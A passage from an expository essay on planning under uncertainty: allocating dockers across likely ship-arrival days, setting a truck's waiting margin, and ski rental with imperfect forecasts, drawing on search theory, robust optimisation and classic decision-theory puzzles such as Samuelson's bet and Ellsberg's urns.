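The share is below *r* because late germinators produce seeds in every year, so they resemble money that a gambler keeps back. Kelly found that when the track takes a cut of the stakes, the gambler should keep a fraction *b* of the capital and bet pᵢ − *b*/oᵢ on each result, or nothing if that is negative. Setting the odds to *c* and treating the late seeds as the money kept back gives the formula for seeds. Exact proportionality therefore also requires that there be no useful reserve, such as dockers who could work on either day.

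ten Brink and colleagues also let the start of good conditions vary continuously. The best strategy then delayed germination on average and spread it over more dates, which combines a safety margin with a divided budget.

### The square-root rule

A proportional split sometimes does no better on average than an equal split that ignores the probabilities. Suppose a ship has a 90% chance of coming on Monday and a 10% chance of coming on Tuesday. With 90 dockers on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, unloading takes 1.1 hours if it comes on Monday and 10 hours if it comes on Tuesday, for an average of 2 hours. With 50 dockers on each day, unloading always takes 2 hours. With 75 on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, it averages 1.6 hours and never takes more than 4.

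Cohen and Shenker (2002), in *Replication Strategies in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks*, found this pattern in file-sharing networks where users look for a file by asking computers at random. A file with twice as many copies takes half as many attempts to find, so the average search length is proportional to the sum of pᵢ/mᵢ, where pᵢ is the file's share of requests and mᵢ is its number of copies. With *n* files and B copies in total, a proportional split makes every term 1/B, so the sum is *n*/B. An equal split gives each file B/*n* copies, and the sum is also *n*/B.

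Cohen and Shenker proved that every split between the equal and proportional ones has a shorter average search than either, and that the square-root split has the shortest, which can cut the average by almost half for two files if one is far more popular. The equal split minimises the longest search, like the worst-case port. The advantage of the proportional split is that every copy receives the same number of requests, so no computer holding a popular file gets overloaded.

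*Optimal random search for a single hidden target* (Snider, 2010) reaches the square-root rule for a searcher who samples places at random and must get very close to the target to find it. Scientific American's *Face Value* reports the same rule for security screening. In a model by William Press, a traveller nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist should face three times as many checks. In both problems, the loss falls as 1/*m*, because sampling a place or person twice as often halves the average wait until the search succeeds.

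### Cut-offs in search

Search theory, which began with Bernard Koopman's work for the US Navy in the Second World War, often uses exponential losses. Koopman's *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) studied how to divide a limited search effort, and *The Theory of Search* (1958) treated the problem as convex programming. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) uses a recent version of the model, in which the searcher has a probability that the target is in each cell of a map and knows the chance of detecting a target in that cell for any amount of effort. If each extra hour of searching succeeds in a fixed fraction of the cases where earlier hours failed, the chance of failure falls exponentially.

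*On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) explains how to find the best division of effort. The searcher ranks places by the value of a little more effort in each and starts with the highest. That value falls as effort accumulates, until a second place is equally good and the searcher divides effort between them. For two cells with probabilities of 90% and 10% and a decay rate of 0.05 an hour, the first 44 of 100 hours go to the first cell. The searcher splits the other 56 equally, for totals of 72 and 28 hours.

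The shares therefore depend on the size of the budget. With 1,000 hours, the difference is still 44, so the split is nearly equal, at 522 to 478. With 40 hours, the second cell gets nothing unless its probability exceeds 11.9%. Raising the estimate from 10% to 11% doesn't change the plan, even if the target is in that cell. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) likewise finds that giving the target's true location a higher probability doesn't always improve the chance of finding it, although it does if the total effort is large enough.

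The choice of rule can matter less than these differences suggest. With 100 hours to allocate, the chance of failure is 4.9% with the best split, 5.0% with the square-root split, 7.1% with the proportional split, 8.2% with an equal split and 10.6% if all the hours go to the first cell.

### From one scenario to an equal split

Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, connect most of these rules with a single number, β, which is higher for gamblers more willing to take risks. Their gambler maximises

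(1/β) × log E[(bᵢoᵢ)^β],

where E is the average over the results. For β below 1, the best share for each result is proportional to

pᵢ^(1/(1 − β)) × oᵢ^(β/(1 − β)).

If all results are equally likely, the second factor is the same for each and has no effect. The table shows the split between probabilities of 90% and 10%.

| β | Share is proportional to | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything on the most probable result | 100 and 0 |
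| 1/2 | pᵢ² | 98.8 and 1.2 |
| Approaching 0 | pᵢ | 90 and 10 |
| −1 | √pᵢ | 75 and 25 |
| −3 | Fourth root of pᵢ | 63 and 37 |
| Approaching −∞ | Equal shares | 50 and 50 |

*A resource theory of gambling* (2025) uses the same power of the probability. Setting β to −1 minimises the average of 1/*m*, which is the port's unloading problem, so choosing average unloading time as the measure implies the square-root rule. For the paper's gambler, proportional betting is one point on a scale from maximising the average return to maximising the worst return.

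Organisations may use proportional splits where none of these models supports one. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) studied how to divide a limited budget for protecting sites, assuming that each unit spent on a site has a constant effect. The best policy was to concentrate spending where it had the most impact when the threat was chance events, and to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when an enemy chose the target. Neither policy matched the proportional scheme that Golany and colleagues describe as common practice.

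### When scenarios differ in severity

So far, both arrival days have had the same loss curve. If the losses on day *i* are sᵢ times as large, the planner minimises the sum of pᵢ × sᵢ × L(mᵢ), where L is the common curve. The product pᵢsᵢ then replaces the probability in every formula.

Suppose each hour of unloading costs 1 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, when the berth is in demand. The weights change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.4, and the square-root split changes from 75 and 25 to 60 and 40. If the loss is exponential with a decay rate of 0.05, the same change in weights moves the split from 72 and 28 to 58 and 42. With linear benefits, all the dockers still work on Monday, and they would move to Tuesday only if a docker was worth more than nine times as much then as on Monday.

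*Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) uses importance weights in this way. When the total amount of feedback is large, its best allocation is proportional to the square roots of the weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its formulas give a loss 20% lower than an equal allocation does, the same percentage reduction as the port's move from 2 hours to 1.6.

The substitution also works for one shared margin. Gneiting proves that if each outcome's loss is multiplied by a weight that depends only on that outcome, the best choice is the same as with unweighted losses and probabilities that have been multiplied by those weights and rescaled to add up to 1. Under squared costs, giving the late scenario a weight of 4 turns a 5% probability into 0.2/1.15, or 17.4%. The margin is then 17.4% of an hour, or 10.4 minutes, the same as when lateness had four times the weight of earliness.

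Logarithmic payoffs are an exception if severity multiplies the amount inside the logarithm. Suppose each docker's work is worth four times as much on Tuesday. Tuesday's payoff is then ln(4*m*), which equals ln 4 + ln *m*. The choice of *m* doesn't affect ln 4, so the split stays at 90 and 10. In Kelly's analysis, the gambler "ignores the posted odds" for the same reason. If severity instead multiplies the whole payoff, so that Tuesday's is 4 × ln *m*, it counts as usual and the split becomes 69 and 31.

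Severity can influence a worst-case planner even more strongly, because the planner ignores probability. If each hour costs four times as much on Tuesday, the minimax split is 20 dockers on Monday and 80 on Tuesday, although Tuesday has only a 10% probability. Compared with the 60 to 40 split, this lowers the largest cost from 10 to 5 but raises the average cost from 2.5 to 5.

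## How accurate the arrival-time distribution must be

How accurate the arrival-time distribution must be depends on the decision. An error in the distribution raises costs only if it leads planners to choose a worse plan, and the size of error needed to do that varies widely between decisions. Critics of expected-cost planning say that planners rarely know the distribution well enough to use it, while supporters reply that a rough estimate is often enough.

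### The truck's room for error

The haulier estimates that 5% of ships are an hour late and therefore allows no margin. That plan is cheaper on average than the minimax plan unless the true figure is above 20%, four times the estimate.

Above 20%, full cover has the lowest expected cost, so the estimate only has to fall on the right side of 20%. If the true value is 5%, an estimate of 1% or 19% leads to the same plan as a perfect one.

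If the estimate of *p* falls on the wrong side of 20%, the resulting plan costs 300 × |*p* − 0.2| more than the best plan. A haulier who allows no margin overpays by 3 when *p* is 21% and by 90 when *p* is 50%. Estimates are most likely to fall on the wrong side when *p* is close to 20%, where the mistake adds the least cost.

The room for error shrinks as the cost of lateness rises. If a late minute cost 9 times as much as an early one, the threshold would be 10%. At 19 times, it would be 5%, so an estimate of 5% would have no room for error. If the true probability were then 10%, having no margin would cost 114 on average, compared with 57 for the minimax plan.

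When the delay can take any value, the haulier needs to know only its 80th percentile. Suppose delays are spread evenly between 0 and 60 minutes, so that the best margin is 48 minutes and costs 24 on average. Estimating the percentile 6 minutes too low raises the average cost to 25.5, and estimating it 12 minutes too low raises it to 30. Doubling the error quadruples the extra cost, so small errors add little. Errors elsewhere in the distribution add nothing, as long as they leave the 80th percentile unchanged.

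The Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true distributions gives a general limit on the loss. When the delay changes by a minute, the difference in cost between any two margins changes by at most *e* + *l*. The haulier's margin costs no more than any other under the estimated distribution, so under the true one it costs at most (*e* + *l*) × W more than the best margin, where W is the distance in minutes. For the truck, the limit is 5 per minute of distance. If *p* is 25% instead of 5%, the distance is 12 minutes and the limit is 60, although the actual loss is 15.

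### Renting or buying when the season's end is unknown

Errors in the arrival-time distribution do little harm in the truck example because costs build up minute by minute. In the ski rental problem, a single decision can add a large cost at once. A skier who doesn't know when the season will end can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for *b*. A haulier faces the same choice when a truck has to wait at a port for an unknown number of days and the port sells both daily parking and a season pass.

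The usual worst-case rule is to rent for *b* − 1 days and buy on day *b*. If the season ends before day *b*, the skier has paid only rent, which was the cheapest choice. If the season reaches day *b*, the skier has paid *b* − 1 in rent and *b* for the skis, or 2*b* − 1 in total. Buying on the first day would have cost *b*. The rule therefore never costs more than twice as much as the best choice in hindsight. A rule's competitive ratio is the largest possible ratio of its cost to the cost of the best choice in hindsight.

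No other fixed buying day has a lower ratio. If the skier buys on day *t*, the worst season ends that evening, and the skier pays *t* − 1 + *b*.

1. If *t* is at most *b*, renting throughout would have cost *t*. The ratio is 1 + (*b* − 1)/*t*, which falls as *t* grows.
2. If *t* is at least *b*, buying at once would have cost *b*. The ratio is 1 + (*t* − 1)/*b*, which rises as *t* grows.
3. The lowest point is where the two formulas meet, at *t* = *b*, and the ratio there is 2 − 1/*b*.

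Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, credit this result to Karlin and colleagues (1986). A skier who picks the buying day at random, with suitable probabilities, can lower the ratio to about 1.58 on average.

This rule differs from the worst-case plans for the truck. The minimax plan is to buy on the first day, because that costs *b* however long the season lasts and every other plan can cost more. Under minimax regret, all buying days from 1 to *b* are tied, because each has the same largest regret, *b* − 1. Measuring the ratio instead of the difference makes day *b* the best choice, because wasting *b* − 1 matters less in a long season than in a short one.

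### What a forecast adds

In *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, Kim and Fan (2026) give an example in which skis cost 3 and the season lasts 1 day with probability 80% or 5 days with probability 20%.

| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Buy on day 1 | 3.0 |
| Buy on day 2 | 1.6 |
| Buy on day 3 (the worst-case rule) | 1.8 |
| Buy on day 4 | 2.0 |
| Buy on day 5 | 2.2 |
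| Never buy | 1.8 |

A skier who plans to buy on day 2 pays 1 in a short season and 1 + 3 = 4 in a long one, an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The plan works because any season that reaches day 2 lasts until day 5. A skier who knows only the average length, 1.8 days, doesn't know this. If that skier assumes the season will last exactly 1.8 days, it seems too short to justify buying, and never buying costs 1.8 on average.

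The plan can still be good when the forecast's probabilities are badly wrong. If 40% of seasons are long, buying on day 2 costs 2.2 on average, compared with 2.6 for the worst-case rule. Buying on day 2 remains the best choice until two-thirds of seasons are long.

An error in the timing does much more harm. Suppose 80% of seasons are short, as forecast, but they last 2 days instead of 1. The skier buys on day 2 in every season, and four times out of five the season ends that evening. The plan costs 4 on average, against 2.6 for the worst-case rule. Yet both errors put the forecast at the same Wasserstein distance from the truth, 0.8 days, because doubling the share of long seasons moves 20% of the probability by four days and lengthening the short seasons moves 80% of it by one day.

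### Keeping the buying day within limits

Kim and Fan protect the skier from bad forecasts with what they call the clamp policy. The skier chooses a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 and works out the best buying day under the forecast. If that day falls outside the range from day λ*b* to day *b*/λ, the skier moves it to the nearer limit. A λ close to 1 makes the skier buy at about the same time as under the worst-case rule, while a λ close to 0 leaves almost any forecast unchanged.

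The policy's competitive ratio is at most

1 + 1/λ − 1/*b*,

however wrong the forecast is. This follows from the two formulas for a fixed buying day. At the later limit, *t* = *b*/λ, the ratio 1 + (*t* − 1)/*b* is exactly this number. At the earlier limit, *t* = λ*b*, the ratio 1 + (*b* − 1)/*t* is slightly smaller, and between the limits it is smaller still. Setting λ to 1 gives 2 − 1/*b*, the guarantee of the worst-case rule.

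In the example where skis cost 3, a λ of 1/2 allows the skier to buy on any day from 2 to 6. The skier can still plan to buy on day 2, at an average cost of 1.6, and has a guarantee of 2.67. A λ of 0.7 allows only days 3 and 4. This improves the guarantee to 2.10, but the skier has to buy on day 3 and loses the benefit of the forecast.

The limits can't always stop a small forecast error from raising the cost sharply, as a larger case shows. Kim and Fan consider seasons that last either two-thirds of *b* or twice *b*, with equal probability. If *b* is 36, the seasons last 24 or 72 days, and the best plan is to buy on day 25, at an average cost of 42. An older method, which uses a forecast only to choose between an early and a late buying day, costs about 48. But if the short seasons last 25 days instead of 24, the skier who buys on day 25 pays 24 + 36 = 60 in every season. With λ at 1/3,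 the clamp policy allows buying on any day from 12 to 108, so it doesn't prevent this.

Kim and Fan prove that an error in the forecast can raise the average cost of a given buying day by at most *b* for each day of Wasserstein distance. In this case the distance is half a day and the limit is 18, which is exactly the increase from 42 to 60. They use the same fact to give a second guarantee, which depends on the quality of the forecast. Let *h* be the average cost with hindsight according to the forecast, and let ρ be the forecast cost of the plan divided by *h*. The true ratio is then at most

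(ρ + *b*W/*h*) / (1 − W/*h*).

With *h* = 30 and ρ = 1.4, a forecast error of half a day gives a limit of 2.03, while the worst-case rule guarantees 1.97 without any forecast. The skier's guarantee is therefore better only if the forecast is within about 0.45 days of the truth, which is a demanding standard for a season that might last ten weeks.

Guarantees cover the worst error of a given size, but typical errors do less damage. Kim and Fan tested a version of their method that picks the buying day at random and keeps the competitive ratio below 1.7. The true seasons averaged 90 days and skis cost 50. They changed the forecast at random, moving it increasingly far from the truth. The method's cost rose only slightly, and it performed better than two adaptations of the older method throughout. The test was lenient, because a forecast centred on 90 days can be wrong by several weeks and still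 show correctly that buying is worthwhile.

### Waiting a little longer

Cui and Dinitz deal with timing errors directly by adding a safety margin to the buying day. Their rule has three steps.

1. Find the best plan under the forecast, and call the number of rental days in that plan K. If the best plan is never to buy, K is infinite.
2. Find the first day, U, after which the forecast gives the season at most a 1/√*b* chance of continuing.
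3. Take the smaller of K and U, rent for that many days plus another √*b*, and then buy if the season is still going.

If skis cost 36, the extra wait is 6 days. The forecast of 24 or 72 days gives K = 24 and U = 72, so the skier rents for 30 days and buys on day 31.

| Plan | Average cost if the forecast is right | Average cost if short seasons last 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| Buy on day 25 (best under the forecast) | 42 | 60 |
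| Buy on day 31 (after waiting 6 more days) | 45 | 45.5 |
| Buy on day 36 (the worst-case rule) | 47.5 | 48 |

The wait adds 3 to the average cost when the forecast is right and saves 14.5 when it is wrong by one day.

The cut-off in step 2 protects against forecasts that would keep the skier renting for too long. Suppose the forecast gives probability 1 to a 20-day season. The best plan under that forecast is never to buy, but U is 20, so the cut-off has the skier buy after 26 days. If the forecast is right, the season ends before the purchase and the cut-off adds no cost. If the season lasts 200 days, the skier pays 26 + 36 = 62 instead of the 200 that renting throughout would cost.

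Cui and Dinitz measure loss as the rule's average cost minus that of the best plan for the true distribution. They don't compare it with hindsight because even a perfect forecast can't match that. If the season is equally likely to last *b*/2 or 2*b* days, the best plan costs *b* on average, while a skier who knew the length in advance would pay only three-quarters of *b*. They prove that the loss is at most a constant multiple of

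the smaller of √*b* × max(W, 1) and *b* log *b*,

where W is the Wasserstein distance in days between the forecast and the truth.

The first quantity comes mainly from two costs. Waiting √*b* extra days adds at most √*b* in rent. The skier also buys skis needlessly if a season forecast to end before the original buying day lasts more than √*b* days longer than forecast. Each such error moves probability by more than √*b* days, so a total distance of W allows it in at most a W/√*b* share of seasons. Each of those seasons costs up to *b* extra, so together they add at most *b* × W/√*b*, or W√*b*, to the expected cost.

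A skier who buys on the first day never loses more than *b*, even without a forecast. The bound improves on this only if the distance is well below √*b* days. If skis cost 100, the error must be less than about 10 days, and smaller still once the constant is included. At that price the second quantity, *b* log *b*, is about 460, so a skier who trusts a very bad forecast can do worse than one who ignores it, although the cut-off limits the loss.

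If this ceiling is too high, a planner can apply the rule and then keep the buying day between roughly λ*b* and *b*/λ, much as in the clamp policy. Cui and Dinitz prove that the average cost is then at most 1 + 1/λ times that of the best plan for the true distribution. However, the guarantee for an accurate forecast weakens by a factor of 1 + λ.

### Why no rule can do much better

For the truck, the loss is at most proportional to the Wasserstein distance. Cui and Dinitz prove that no ski-rental rule has a similar guarantee, even if the bound includes an extra term that grows more slowly than *b*, such as *b*^0.9. This is because two distributions can be very close and still require different plans.

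Suppose skis cost 100. In a mild climate, the season lasts 1 day with probability 60% and 109 days with probability 40%. In a changeable climate, it lasts 1 day with probability 50%, 10 days with probability 10% and 109 days with probability 40%. The two distributions are 0.9 days apart. In the mild climate, the best plan is to buy after one day, at an average cost of 41. In the changeable climate, the best plan is never to buy, at an average cost of 45.1. If a skier's forecast lies between the two, buying within about the first nine days costs at least 5.9 more than the best plan in the changeable climate, while waiting longer costs at least 3.2 more than the best plan in the mild one.

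The unavoidable loss grows with √*b*. When skis cost 10,000, the matching pair of distributions is still about a day apart, but any fixed plan loses at least 48 under one of them. The √*b* in the bound therefore can't be any smaller for a guarantee of that form. Even a distance of about 1/*b* days can cause a loss that doesn't shrink as *b* grows, because a tiny probability that skiing ends just after the purchase matters when the skis are expensive.

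The *b* log *b* ceiling is also unavoidable for any rule whose loss is of order √*b* when the forecast is right. Cui and Dinitz show this with a forecast that makes long renting look sensible. If skis cost 100, the forecast gives the season a 2% chance of ending each day for about 231 days, and a 0.5% chance each day after that. During the first period, renting for one more day costs 1 and has a 2% chance of avoiding a purchase of 100, so it saves 1 on average, after the rent. Once the chance falls to 0.5%, the skier should buy. Any rule that does nearly as well as possible under this forecast must therefore keep renting for a long time. If the season goes on almost indefinitely, the skier pays all that rent and then has to buy the skis anyway.

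These results establish how the loss grows when *b* is large, but not the constant multipliers. For skis costing 36, the table of three buying days is a better guide than the bound.

### When the size of the error is known

Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2022), in *Beyond IID*, study a planner who doesn't know the true distribution but knows how far it can be from past data, and apply this to ski rental, stock ordering and pricing. For ski rental, according to Cui and Dinitz, the planner's loss is at most a constant multiple of √(*b*W) + W.

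Knowing the distance helps the skier choose how long to wait. Waiting *s* extra days costs up to *s* in rent and up to *b*W/*s* in needless purchases. The total is lowest at *s* = √(*b*W). A skier who knows the forecast is perfect waits no extra days, and one who knows it is useless can ignore it and buy on the first day. The table gives each bound for skis costing 100, without the constant multipliers.

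| Distance between forecast and truth | Distance unknown | Distance known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 10 | 0 |
| 4 days | 40 | 24 |
| 9 days | 90 | 39 |
| 100 days | 460 | 100 |

Besbes and colleagues left open how well a planner could do without knowing the distance, and Cui and Dinitz set out to answer this. A planner who has compared old forecasts with what happened is somewhere between knowing the distance and not knowing it. The planner can use past errors to estimate how long to wait, but the next error may be larger.

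### Learning from a small number of records

A haulier with few records has to estimate *p* from them. Suppose the haulier has records of 12 voyages and treats the share of late ships as the true probability. The haulier then allows no margin if at most two ships were late, since that share is under 20%, and chooses full cover if three or more were late. The table gives the average cost of this method over all the records the haulier might have had.

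| True *p* | Best plan | Plan based on 12 records | Minimax plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 12.9 | 48 |
| 10% | 24 | 27.3 | 48 |
| 15% | 36 | 40.0 | 48 |
| 20% | 48 | 48.0 | 48 |
| 25% | 45 | 50.9 | 48 |
| 30% | 42 | 49.6 | 48 |
| 40% | 36 | 41.0 | 48 |

The minimax plan is cheaper only when *p* is between 20% and about 32%, and then by no more than 3. When *p* is 5%, the 12 records lead to the wrong plan about one time in 50. The haulier's task is easy, however, because only one probability is unknown. A dozen records would be much less informative about a route with twenty legs, or about delays that could last anywhere from a minute to a week.

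For harder problems, researchers have compared sample averages with distributionally robust plans, which guard against every distribution in a set. The recent tests below mostly concern uncertain demand, and none uses arrival times. Stock ordering has the same cost structure as the truck problem, so the comparison may carry over, but the percentages depend on the prices and products in each test.

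Salač, Kupper and Sutter (2025) describe the theoretical trade-off in *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making*. Under fairly mild conditions, a plan based on sample averages approaches the best plan as records accumulate, but it overreacts to chance features of a small sample. A robust plan is steadier, but it may never reach the best plan if the set of distributions stays the same size. In the truck example, suppose delays can't exceed an hour and the haulier always guards against distributions up to 10 minutes away from the records. The margin then stays at 48 minutes, and even after a million voyages with 5% of ships late, the haulier still pays 48 on average instead of 12.

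Planners can close the gap by shrinking the set as they collect more records. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (Dai and Ho, 2026) examines plans that guard against small deviations around each past record and leave some decisions until later. Under standard conditions, these plans approach the best plan as the number of records grows and the deviations shrink, provided that the set of possible outcomes has a suitable shape. The budget of uncertainty, which limits how many legs of a route can take their full delay, gives a suitable shape if it is not a whole number, so a planner with a budget of 2 could use 2.01 instead.

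In *Harmonizing SAA and DRO*, Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) combine sample average approximation (SAA) with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). They argue that sample averages work well when data is plentiful and that robust plans based on summary figures, such as the mean, work well when it is scarce. A planner often can't tell which situation applies, since 100 records may be plenty for one store but far too few for a network of stores. Their method mixes the two objectives and gives the robust one a weight of C/√N, where C is a constant and N is the number of records, so quadrupling the records halves the weight.

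They tested the method on a network of stores that must stock up before demand is known and can move goods between stores afterwards. The benchmark was a plan based on 100 demand scenarios. The table shows how much the cost of a plan built from fewer scenarios differed from the benchmark's cost.

| Scenarios used | Sample average, random selection | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 224% | 1.05% |
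| 20 | 62% | 1.04% |
| 30 | 25% | 1.02% |
| 40 | 15% | 0.86% |
| 50 | 11% | 0.66% |

The sample average was off by 274% with 10 scenarios and 9% with 50, even when a search algorithm chose the scenarios instead of drawing them at random. But the mixed method had an advantage, because it also used summary information from all 100 scenarios. The test is strong evidence that a reliable mean and spread can make up for a shortage of individual records. It is weaker evidence about a planner who has only ten records and must estimate the mean and spread from them.

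Papavassilopoulos, Hanasusanto and Wang (2025) tested that situation in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty*. In their model, a clothing manufacturer with ten past observations of demand buys material and makes a first batch, then can make more at extra cost once demand is known. They compared robust plans with one that assumed every level of demand up to a maximum was equally likely. When this assumption was true, a plan based on a Wasserstein set did almost as well. When demand was usually low, averaging 29% of the maximum instead of 50%, the Wasserstein plan earned about 141% more in one case than the plan that assumed equal likelihood.

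A manufacturer who assumes an average of 50% when the truth is 29% will make far too much, and ten observations are enough to reveal the mistake. The results of Papavassilopoulos and colleagues therefore show the danger of assuming a distribution without checking it. But they didn't include a plan based on the plain average of the ten observations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from looking at the data and how much from guarding against other distributions.

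### When the future differs from the past

More records help only if the future resembles the period they come from. After 1,000 voyages with 5% of ships late, the haulier can be confident that the probability of a late ship was between about 3.6% and 6.4% during that period. If congestion then raises that probability to 25%, having no margin costs 60 on average, more than either worst-case plan.

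Salač and colleagues separate uncertainty that more data can remove from uncertainty that it cannot, such as differences between the sources of the data. This affects how large a planner should make a Wasserstein set, because the planner can reduce the allowance for having few records as records accumulate but must keep the allowance for change. A haulier who thinks the share of late ships could plausibly rise above 20% has a reason to choose 48 minutes, however many old records are available.

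Another response is to rely on recent records. Suppose the haulier has 100 records and the probability of a late ship rose from 5% to 30% for the last 12. About 8% of ships in the full record were late, so a haulier who uses all of it allows no margin and now pays 72 on average. Using only the last 12 records lowers the average cost to 49.6, against 42 for the best plan. If the probability had stayed at 5%, discarding the other 88 records would have raised the average cost only from 12 to 12.9. Discarding them works well here because the haulier needs so little information to schedule the truck. For a plan that depends on many probabilities, discarding most of the data would raise the average cost much more.

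Sometimes a planner has no records for the decision at hand, as when a haulier starts using a new port. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, studied this problem for shops that must order a new product using only the sales of similar ones. Their method uses the differences among existing products to infer which distributions a new product might plausibly have, then guards against the worst of those. They compared it with five others, including one that pools all the sales records and uses their average, and one that guards against distributions within a Wasserstein distance of the pooled records.

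Their simulations involved two items, with demand distributions drawn at random. The table gives average costs, where a negative cost is a profit.

| Existing sources | Records from each | Pooled average | Wasserstein plan | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 to 100 | 42.37 | 42.37 | 35.26 |
| 2 | 200 to 500 | 39.93 | 39.93 | 7.53 |
| 20 | 30 to 100 | 19.68 | 19.68 | −18.35 |
| 20 | 200 to 500 | 8.25 | 8.25 | −20.66 |

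The pooled average and the Wasserstein plan tie in every row. The allowance doesn't change the best choice, just as it didn't for the truck when its delays had no upper limit. With this kind of cost, a Wasserstein set with no upper limit gives a planner no protection against change.

The pooled plan also improved much more with new sources than with extra records from the same sources. With two sources, collecting several times as many records from each lowered its cost by about 2.4. Moving from 2 sources to 20 lowered it by about 23, even with few records from each. For a haulier about to use a new port, a few dozen arrivals at each of many ports may be more useful than a long history from two.

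Differences between the methods were much smaller with real sales from a coffee retailer in New York. Li and colleagues planned for each of five coffee products using only the sales of the other four. For the first product, the pooled average and the Wasserstein plan both cost 88.72 and the proposed method cost 86.25, a saving of just under 3%. The proposed method had the lowest cost for four of the five products. For the fifth, the best plan came from assuming that the new product's demand was some mixture of the others'.

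## Rare and ruinous late arrivals

In the examples so far, a ship that was an hour late cost the haulier at most 240. Now suppose that instead of paying 4 per minute, the haulier loses a contract worth 10,000 if the truck leaves after its booked slot, however late it is. Waiting still costs 1 per minute, and the ship is still either on time or 60 minutes late.

A 30-minute margin now adds waiting without preventing the loss, so the only plans worth considering are no margin and full cover. No margin costs 10,000*p* on average, and full cover costs 60 × (1 − *p*). Full cover is cheaper when

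10,000*p* > 60 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 60/10,060,

which is about 0.6%. At the haulier's estimate of 5%, no margin costs 500 on average and full cover costs 57. The minimax plan is also full cover, because any shorter margin could cost 10,000.

Minimising average cost can therefore justify a long margin for an unlikely delay. In this example, worst-case and expected-cost planning lead to different plans only if *p* is below 0.6%, and the haulier may have trouble finding out whether it is.

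### Learning about events that have not happened

If every ship in the haulier's records was on time, the haulier has to estimate the probability of something that has not yet happened. Surgeons have the same problem with a complication that none of their patients has had. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a formula that they credit to Hanley. After *n* cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

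If each ship has an independent probability *p* of being late, the chance of *n* punctual ships in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, that happens when *np* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. To bring the upper limit down to 0.6%, the haulier needs about 500 punctual arrivals in a row, or nearly ten years of weekly ships. If one ship were late, it would need about 800 arrivals in total.

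| Cost of any lateness | Full cover is cheaper on average if *p* exceeds | Punctual arrivals needed to put *p* below that |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.7% | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | about 500 |
| 100,000 | 0.06% | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006% | about 50,000 |

The average cost depends only on the average value of *p*, given what the planner knows, so an expected-cost planner doesn't have to wait for 95% confidence. If the haulier began by treating all values of *p* as equally likely, that average is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* punctual ships and drops below the threshold after 166. Under another common starting assumption, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, it drops below the threshold after only 83. After 100 punctual ships, then, two expected-cost planners with the same records could choose opposite plans because they started from different assumptions.

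### One voyage or many

Critics of expected cost also say that an average means little to someone who will make the decision only once. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson tests the underlying idea that repetition makes a risk acceptable. He offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take 100 such bets. Over 100 tosses, a bettor comes out ahead with at least 34 wins, and the chance of that is over 99%.

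Samuelson argued that this is inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility, which is the average of how much each outcome matters to the person, rather than the average amount of money. Suppose the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, they would want to refuse the last one, so 99 tosses are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

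Over many voyages, the average loss per voyage becomes more predictable, but the total loss can grow large enough to bankrupt a haulier. If the chance of a late ship is 0.3%, having no margin costs 30 a voyage on average, about half as much as full cover. A haulier with enough cash to survive one loss of 10,000 but not two can't go bankrupt on a single voyage, but over 100 voyages the chance of at least two late ships is 3.7%.

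Samuelson's remedy is to divide risks among more people. An insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss. If it also has twice as many owners, each owner's largest possible loss stays the same and becomes less probable. If 100 hauliers with one voyage each shared all their losses equally, each would pay 100 for every late ship. More than 99% of the time, each would pay 200 or less in total.

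In a footnote, Samuelson warned against applying the theorem too broadly, because someone who refuses one bet might accept it when richer. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) argues that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". But according to *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024), Ross's result requires a limit on how bad a loss can be for the person and no limit on how good a gain can be. The result is therefore least helpful when a loss would be ruinous.

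Economists usually assume that people become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer. Whelan found that such people need more wealth to accept more bets. In one example with Samuelson's stakes, a person needs $401 to accept one bet and $1,103 to accept 11. Much of that increase arises because Whelan considers only bets that can't wipe the person out, and 11 losses would cost $1,100. But the pattern also appears when the stakes are small compared with the person's wealth.

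The number of voyages therefore doesn't determine which rule to use. A haulier who books only one truck can still minimise an average, after giving ruinous bills extra weight. But the haulier needs a probability to calculate that average, and Samuelson's example provides one because the coin's odds are known.

### Ellsberg's urns

Some decision theorists hold that a rational person always acts as if every event had a probability, even when there are no statistics on it. Leonard Savage derived this from a set of axioms. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described choices that reasonable people make that violate those axioms.

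An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100.

1. Would you rather bet on red or on black? Many people choose red.
2. Would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"? Many of the same people choose "black or yellow".

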